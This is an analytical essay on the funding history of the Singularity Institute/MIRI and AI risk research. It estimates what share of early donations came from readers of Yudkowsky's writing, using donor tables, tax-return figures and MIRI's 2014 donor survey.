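Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. According to Forbes India, Tuna left journalism in 2011 to work on their giving and spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts. Many told her to choose causes she felt passionate about, but she did not take that advice.

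She looked instead for problems that affected many people, that few others were working on and where donors could make real progress. This brought her to effective altruism, and Forbes India traces the couple's early interest in AI to that movement. The article does not mention Yudkowsky or LessWrong. Tallinn has said that Moskovitz came to the subject independently of him.

Tuna's first documented contact with the institute's case was through Karnofsky's 2012 critique of it. He thanked her, along with Amodei and Beckstead, for comments on a draft, so she knew the main arguments on at least one side more than two years before Bostrom's book appeared. She may also have read the Sequences, but there is no sign that they led her to give.

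The couple gave money to AI risk work soon after Karnofsky changed his mind. In 2015 they gave $1 million to FLI for the same research programme that Musk supported. The next year Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on AI risk than on its other subjects, though not necessarily by spending more money on it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. That stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, and the couple have moved it into a non-profit vehicle.

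MIRI credits Open Philanthropy with a total of $15,925,143. The first grant, in 2016, was $500,000, and a three-year grant of $3.75 million followed in 2017. The largest, in 2020, was about $7.7 million, including Ben Delo's contribution. Other grants make up the remaining $4 million or so. The total is about $3.9 million more than MIRI lists for Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Thiel and Buterin combined.

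This money was vital to MIRI but a very small part of the couple's giving. They have donated more than $4 billion, mostly to other causes, of which global health is the largest, and less than half of one per cent went to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI was nearly twice the total it has given MIRI. Karnofsky came to accept that the danger was real, but he did not conclude that the people who had first warned him about it should get most of the money.

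### Musk and *Superintelligence*

Musk's gift in January 2015 was 19 times the size of McCaleb's donation a year earlier. It went to FLI and funded a grant competition for researchers. MIRI was one of many recipients. By 2026 MIRI had received $412,252 from FLI, equal to about 4 per cent of Musk's gift, and some of that money may have come from other donors.

Musk had read Bostrom, and in August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He gave the $10 million five months later. This looks very like the path from reading to donating that Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2000, except that the author was Bostrom.

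But Musk was worried about AI before Bostrom's book came out in July 2014. His biographer Walter Isaacson writes that Musk met Demis Hassabis of DeepMind in 2012, that Hassabis warned him about AI, and that Musk then put $5 million into the company to monitor its progress. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI. Kahn also traced Musk's concern to DeepMind. The book may still have sharpened his fears and given him something to recommend.

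Musk also met many of the people involved at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, which Yudkowsky, Tallinn, Bostrom and Hassabis attended, less than two weeks before FLI announced the gift. Those meetings could explain the timing of his gift without any influence from Yudkowsky's essays. There seems to be no statement from Musk that he had read Yudkowsky before he gave.

*Superintelligence* owes a good deal to Yudkowsky. Bostrom discusses at length Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The book's central worry, an intelligence explosion in a machine with the wrong goals, was also familiar to Yudkowsky's readers from Overcoming Bias. Researchers at the institute and at Bostrom's centre in Oxford had talked through many of these questions with each other. In May 2011 Tallinn was already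 quoting the unfinished book to Karnofsky, using its division of AI systems into oracles (which answer questions), genies (which carry out wishes) and sovereigns (which act on an open-ended mandate).

Bostrom had ideas of his own, and had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, before the institute existed. His essay "Astronomical Waste", which argued that reducing existential risk mattered more than anything else, was one of the first things Karnofsky's new acquaintances gave him to read. Bostrom also held a post at Oxford, and a university press published his book. Karnofsky's surprise at the book's success suggests that its clearer writing and Bostrom's standing achieved what the institute could not.

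### Direct and indirect influence

Yudkowsky's direct influence on these large gifts was small. Karnofsky read him at length and was not persuaded, and there is no good evidence that Moskovitz, Tuna or Musk gave because they had read him.

Some of the influence on Karnofsky was negative. He recalled that friends he tried the community's arguments on usually found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He also had the impression that the institute's staff thought they might build a general AI themselves, well before anyone else. That made him doubt their judgement, and for years he treated their isolation as evidence against the argument. A more conventional messenger might have won him over sooner, although there were very few in 2007.

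Indirect influence is easier to find. The most concrete link is Tallinn, who came to the subject by reading Yudkowsky and went on to co-found FLI. FLI then held the conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind, and Musk donated to it. Bostrom's book is a second link, since both Musk and Karnofsky took it seriously. The third is the LessWrong readers who joined effective altruism and kept raising the subject with GiveWell until Karnofsky looked into it.

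None of these links was enough to produce the gifts by itself. FLI had other founders, Musk had heard the warning from Hassabis, and Bostrom would probably have written about superintelligence without Yudkowsky. But the sums were so large that even a small share of the credit matters. If Bostrom's book deserves half the credit for Musk's gift, and Yudkowsky deserves a fifth of the credit for the book, Yudkowsky's share of the gift would be a tenth, or $1 million, nearly twice what McCaleb gave.

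These fractions are invented. Several people may each have been indispensable to the same gift, so their shares of the credit could add up to more than the whole. Counting only donors whom Yudkowsky persuaded directly would credit him with none of Musk's $10 million, while counting every gift that depended on him in some way might credit him with all of it.

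## How much of the early money came from readers

Tallinn is the only named large donor who clearly read Yudkowsky before meeting anyone from the institute and who says the reading changed his mind. But the famous donors were probably not typical, and judging by them alone would understate how much of the institute's early money came from readers. In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in the past year how they had first come across it, and most named something Yudkowsky had written. The evidence suggests that readers gave between a third and two-thirds of the money donated to the institute from 2000 to 2014.

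### The donors compared

| Donor | Read Yudkowsky before meeting his circle? | Says reading changed their mind? | Time before the first gift | Another route likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Sabine almost certainly, Brian perhaps | No | About a year after Brian's first dated exchange with him | No |
| Peter Thiel | Probably not | No | Within a year of the dinner | Yes |
| Edwin Evans | Unknown, but gave before the blogs existed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
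| Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | Yes, though he also credits the meeting | Soon after the meeting | Probably, but later |
| Jed McCaleb | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vitalik Buterin | Unknown | No | 17 months after his essay on AI risk | Yes |
| Three anonymous cryptocurrency investors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
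| Holden Karnofsky, for Open Philanthropy | Read him before knowing him, but may have met others first | No | Nine years | Yes |
| Elon Musk | No evidence | No | Five months after he recommended Bostrom's book | Yes |

The evidence that Yudkowsky's writing led a donor to fund AI risk work is strongest for Tallinn. The Atkinses come next, although they may have agreed with Yudkowsky already. Thiel, Karnofsky and Musk all had other routes to the subject. For most of the other donors, nobody has recorded whether his writing led them to give.

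The well-documented cases are biased towards donors who had other ways of hearing about the institute. Journalists ask the founders of Skype and PayPal how they became interested in AI, but seldom ask a programmer who gives $10,000 a year out of a salary. Such a programmer was much less likely than Thiel to meet Yudkowsky at a dinner.

### What the donors of 2013 said

About 35 people answered MIRI's question. According to MIRI, 21 of them first encountered it through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. His writing therefore brought in about 71 per cent of these donors, and the blogs alone about 60 per cent.

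This is the best evidence about the early donors as a group, because MIRI approached nearly everyone who had given more than a fixed sum, while the LessWrong surveys covered only people who chose to take them. But MIRI counted donors rather than dollars, and McCaleb's gift that year equaled 105 gifts of $5,000.

MIRI also asked these donors why they had given. Nearly all said it was partly because they thought its mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned its new focus on technical research. So the writing had introduced most of them to the institute, but many also wanted to see results.

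One donor's account suggests that LessWrong persuaded people through discussion as well as reading. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor describes first coming to believe that Friendly AI was more pressing than earlier concerns, and says the decision to donate depended heavily on MIRI's connection with the site, where the donor was persuaded partly by arguing with other readers. The donor also looked through MIRI's blog and papers and checked some facts, but mostly as a sanity check "after I had been convinced to donate by my interactions on LessWrong".

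Brandon Reinhart was the kind of donor Yudkowsky had hoped his writing would attract. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with *SIAI*, a 2011 analysis of the institute's tax returns. When he began, he had no connection with the institute and had given it nothing except a recent pledge to pay for one person's place at a rationality camp. He spoke to its staff while checking the figures. By the end he had decided to give more than he had pledged, and he quoted one of the Sequences to urge other donors to identify themselves publicly. MIRI now lists his contributions as $50,050.

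MIRI reported that it was still very difficult to win new donors who had not already spent a lot of time with the ideas of effective altruism, rationality or the risks from advanced AI. It planned to steer new contacts towards the communities around those ideas and ask them for money later.

### Income from 2000 to 2014

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives figures from the institute's tax returns beginning with 2010. For earlier years, the table lists known gifts, which are minimums, and the 2009 total that the institute's chief operating officer reported.

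| Year | Gifts | All income | Main known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 | at least $72,000, partly as free housing | — | The Atkinses |
| 2003 | — | — | Unnamed donors to Yudkowsky's fellowship |
| 2004 | at least $44,000 | — | Evans, other regular donors and a matching challenge |
| 2005–06 | at least $200,000 | — | Thiel's first challenge |
| 2007 | at least $323,000 | — | Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell |
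| 2008 | — | less than it spent | — |
| 2009 | — | $632,000 | — |
| 2010 | $756,000 | $915,000 | Thiel and two matching challenges |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $946,000 | Matching challenges |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $1,634,000 | Many individuals |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,722,000 | McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn |
| 2014 | $1,238,000 | $1,128,000 | Many individuals |

At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,450, almost exactly what Yudkowsky had said he needed to live on for a year. *SIAI* attributes the growth in donations from 2006 onward to new large donors. Reinhart had expected a broad base of small gifts from futurists and rationalists, and admitted he had been wrong. In 2010 Thiel's $250,000 still made up about a third of all donations.

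The early returns are not entirely reliable. On paper, the institute started 2006 with $70,179 less than it should have had left from 2005. Reinhart thought this was probably because the previous return's balance sheet did not fully include about $72,000 of spending.

In the later years, much of the difference between gifts and total income came from the Singularity Summit, which brought in $736,000 from 2010 to 2012. Little of this was available for research, because the event earned only slightly more than it cost, according to the institute's staff in GiveWell (2011). In 2012 the institute also received $332,000 from selling assets, and most of that was probably for the Summit itself. In 2014 it lost $129,000 on asset sales, so its total income was less than its gifts.

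Gifts in 2012 are hard to compare with gifts in 2013. Until the Summit was sold, some supporters bought tickets instead of donating, or donated less because they had bought a ticket. The Center for Applied Rationality was also part of the institute during 2012, and some donors moved their giving to it when it separated.

### Estimating the readers' share

The simplest method is to sort the large gifts with known dates by what is known of the donor.

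| Group | Gifts up to early 2014 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Read first | The Atkinses, $72,000; Tallinn, $5,000, half of the 2010–11 match ($62,500) and $100,000 | $239,500 |
| Met first | Thiel, $100,000, $125,000, $250,000 and $250,000 | $725,000 |
| Unknown | Zahra, $123,000; Cartmell, $75,000; Evans, $7,000 and half of the 2010–11 match ($62,500); McCaleb, $525,000 | $792,500 |

Readers gave between $239,500 and $1,032,000 of the $1,757,000 total, or 14 to 59 per cent, depending on how many of the unknown donors were readers. This assumes that Tallinn and Evans split the 2010–11 match evenly, but a different split would make little difference.

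Even the lower figure may be too high. The Thiel Foundation's recorded total is $902,000 more than the four gifts in the table, and most of that money must have arrived by about 2015, when Thiel lost interest. Adding the full $902,000 lowers the range to between 9 and 39 per cent.

This method leaves out people who gave smaller sums, whose gifts made up a large share of the money by 2013. In the twelve months from March 2013, individuals other than McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn gave MIRI $690,000, including matching gifts from their employers. That was 44 per cent of the $1,565,000 MIRI raised from individuals. If 25 in every 35 of these dollars came from people who had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing, in line with the donors' answers, those readers gave about $493,000. Adding Tallinn's $100,000 brings the readers' total to about $593,000, or 38 per cent of the money from individuals.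 If McCaleb was also a reader, the share rises to 71 per cent.

The year's range also depends on how McCaleb's gift is valued. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000. At that rate the whole holding would have brought in $908,000 rather than $525,000, and the range would widen to between 30 and 77 per cent.

The same method can cover all the gifts from 2010 to 2014, which total $4,993,000 in the tax returns. Thiel gave between $500,000 and $1,402,000 of this. The upper figure is his recorded total minus his gifts from 2005 to 2007.

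- For a low estimate, take the higher figure for Thiel and assume that McCaleb was not a reader. That leaves $3,066,000 from everyone else. At 25 in 35, readers gave $2,190,000 of it, or 44 per cent of all gifts.
- For a high estimate, take the lower figure for Thiel. Everyone else gave $3,968,000, of which readers gave $2,834,000. With McCaleb's $525,000 they gave $3,359,000, or 67 per cent.

The low estimate should probably be lower, because it assumes that readers and other donors made gifts of the same average size. If readers gave half as much on average as other donors, they supplied 56 per cent of the $3,066,000, which lowers their share of all gifts to 34 per cent.

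The known gifts of 2000 to 2009 total about $644,000, and adding them hardly changes the range. Of these gifts, the low estimate of reader money includes only the Atkinses' support and Tallinn's first $5,000, while the high estimate includes everything except Thiel's money. Readers' share for the whole period is between 32 and 67 per cent.

These estimates apply the answers of about 35 people in 2014 to donors from several earlier years, so the true figure could lie outside the range. It is clearer that the share from readers grew over time. Before 2007 the blogs did not exist, and Thiel was the institute's main known source of money. By 2013 the institute had hundreds of donors, and most of those who gave at least a few thousand dollars had found it through Yudkowsky's writing.

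Thiel's gift that year also depended partly on readers' donations, at least formally. In its winter fundraiser, MIRI announced that he would match every donation, and would add three dollars for each dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. A reader's first $5,000 would bring in $15,000 from Thiel, so 17 such readers could have claimed $250,000. Readers deserve some credit for his gift unless, like the regular backers of earlier challenges, he would have given the money anyway.

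### MIRI's list of contributors

The institute's own list of contributors is the largest public record of who funded it. In April 2026 the list had 184 entries, totalling about $39.8 million. Twelve of them, each over $500,000, account for 83 per cent of that sum.

The list is a poor guide to the early years because MIRI gives each donor one running total with no dates. Merritt's $750,000 could have arrived at any time. The totals also include matching funds, so some money may be counted twice.

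The list leaves out some of the biggest donors. The three anonymous cryptocurrency investors gave about $20.5 million between them, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million in early 2026, which MIRI announced separately. Together these missing gifts equal about three-quarters of the list's total.

The list also doesn't show how much came from Tallinn. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants count as his, his total could be as much as $5 million. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers in the field, is listed for another $1,101,000, some of which may also have been his.

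MIRI has apparently changed how it records the fund's grants. In November 2021, it had no separate entry for the fund. Seven months later, the EA Forum listed nearly $900,000 in grants from the fund to MIRI. Either most of this money arrived in those months or MIRI had previously recorded some of it under another name, perhaps Tallinn's. A separate MIRI ranking of donors who have given at least $500,000 still omits the fund.

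MIRI also revises old entries. Paul Crowley's total fell from $84,381 in 2021 to $75,934 in 2026, though a running total of gifts should never go down. A few small donors have disappeared from the list.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the choice of dates

How Thiel's giving compares with Tallinn's depends heavily on the date. In 2019 Thiel's total of $1,627,000 was more than twice the roughly $600,000 that Tallinn had given. By November 2021 Tallinn had given $1,085,447, about two-thirds of Thiel's total. By April 2026 he had given another $546,000, which put him just ahead of Thiel.

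In the early period, Thiel, who came to the subject as a dinner guest, clearly gave the institute more than Tallinn, who came to it as a reader. Thiel gave at least $225,000 before Tallinn gave anything, when the institute had few other large donors. Thiel's total was still larger in 2019, but by 2026 the two were tied, or Tallinn was ahead three to one if the fund's grants count as his.

Later gifts can also dominate the calculation. MIRI reported $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, nearly three times what it had received from 2010 to 2016. More than three-quarters of it came from Buterin and one anonymous investor, and it is not publicly known whether the investor was a reader. Any estimate of the readers' share over the institute's entire history would therefore depend mostly on a guess about that investor.

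After that year the institute relied on its reserves. ProPublica records contributions of $596,000 in 2024, against spending of $6.5 million. When MIRI next held a fundraiser, in December 2025, about 350 people gave $1.8 million. According to MIRI, 195 of them were new donors, who gave 38 per cent of the money. New donors gave about $3,500 on average, and returning donors about $7,200. Many of the new donors could have heard of the institute from Yudkowsky's book or the news, so the answers from 2014 don't indicate how they found it.

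### The rest of the field

People also worked on AI risk outside the Singularity Institute. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer on technology, and Yudkowsky's readers were not involved. Including the Oxford institute's funding would lower the readers' share of the field's money before 2015, though only some of its work was about AI.

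Donations became much larger from 2015. Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's research programme was twice as much as MIRI had received in gifts over the previous five years. Adding it to those gifts lowers the high estimate of the readers' share from 67 per cent to 22 per cent. Open Philanthropy's grants then made Moskovitz and Tuna the field's main funders, which lowered the readers' share further.

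Tallinn's first $5,000 is much better evidence of the blog's influence on donors than his later giving. He gave about $144 million to charities from 2020 to 2024, after more than a decade among people who worked on the subject. That is 29 times the gifts the institute received from 2010 to 2014, and if all of it counts as a reader's money, one reader has given more than every other early donor to the institute.

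### Whether the evidence flatters reading

Donors may have overstated the role of the posts, because they knew MIRI was asking and MIRI had an interest in hearing that its founder's writing had brought them in. People may also prefer to say that they found an idea by reading than that a friend talked them into it. But MIRI asked how donors first came into contact with it, which is easier to answer accurately than what persuaded them, and most were recalling something that had happened within the previous seven years.

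Some errors would not matter much. If five of the 25 readers had first heard about the institute from a friend, the share of donors who came through the writing would fall from 71 to 57 per cent, and the first low estimate for 2010 to 2014 would fall from 44 to 35 per cent. Readers would be a minor source of money only if more than half of them were wrong about this, or if their gifts were much smaller than everyone else's.

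These records include almost no one who read Yudkowsky and gave nothing, though presumably thousands of readers did. Karnofsky is an exception because he evaluated charities for a living and published his reasons. Even he planned to attend the 2010 Singularity Summit and encouraged others to go (GiveWell, 2010).

Their absence does not affect the estimate of where the money came from, but it prevents any conclusion about how persuasive the writing was. Most of the donors were readers, but the LessWrong surveys suggest that only a small minority of readers became donors. At Yudkowsky's guess of a thousand readers for each person who helps, 25 donors would imply an audience of 25,000.

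The possibility that meetings, rather than the writing, persuaded people to give is harder to rule out. A donor could have found the institute through a blog post in 2008, gone to meetups for four years, made friends with the staff and then given $5,000 in 2013. MIRI would have counted that person among the 21. Its donors' answers can show that they read the writing first, but not that they would have given without the meetings.

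However, the meetings often depended on the blog, since a stranger had little reason to attend a LessWrong meetup without having read LessWrong. Thiel's dinner was different because Foresight's guests had other reasons to be there. For most of the 25, the writing was probably necessary for the gift, with other people, online or in person, helping to bring it about. Some of them, though, would probably have found the subject later through effective altruism, which by 2013 was sending donors to MIRI on its own.

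### A few like-minded donors

Academic critics argue that a small number of rich people with similar beliefs decided which AI dangers researchers would study. They say the attention to superintelligence reflects the tastes of technology investors, and that it drew money and talent away from work on harms AI was already doing to people with less influence.

The accounts also show that giving was concentrated among a few donors. Three donors gave most of the known gifts to the institute in 2007, and McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn gave 56 per cent of what it raised from individuals in the fundraising year that began in March 2013. Large donors also had a say in running the institute. Evans chaired the board for years, and ProPublica lists Blake Borgeson, another donor, as a board member from 2018. His recorded donations now exceed $500,000.

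Defenders of the early donors can reply that hardly anyone else was willing to pay. In 2002 Yudkowsky expected little from foundations, and he was right for a long time. MIRI began applying for grants in late 2013 and had not received any by the following spring. A charity that waited for a broad range of funders would have done no work in those years. Reinhart also wanted a broader donor base, but for stability, and he thought large gifts were good to have.

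The donors were also less alike than the criticism implies. Thiel wanted to speed up AI development, while Tallinn wants to slow it down. Karnofsky accepted the danger but spent most of Open Philanthropy's money on other causes and other organisations. The source of the money also doesn't show whether the argument is right. Stuart Russell didn't need money from the institute's donors to take it seriously.

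These replies are convincing about the large donors but less so about the small ones. Hundreds of readers giving a few thousand dollars each made the institute less dependent on Thiel, but most of them had learned about AI from the same author on the same two blogs. MIRI then looked for new donors mainly among people who already knew those ideas, because nobody else would give. This brought in more donors but not a much wider range of opinion about which problems MIRI should work on.
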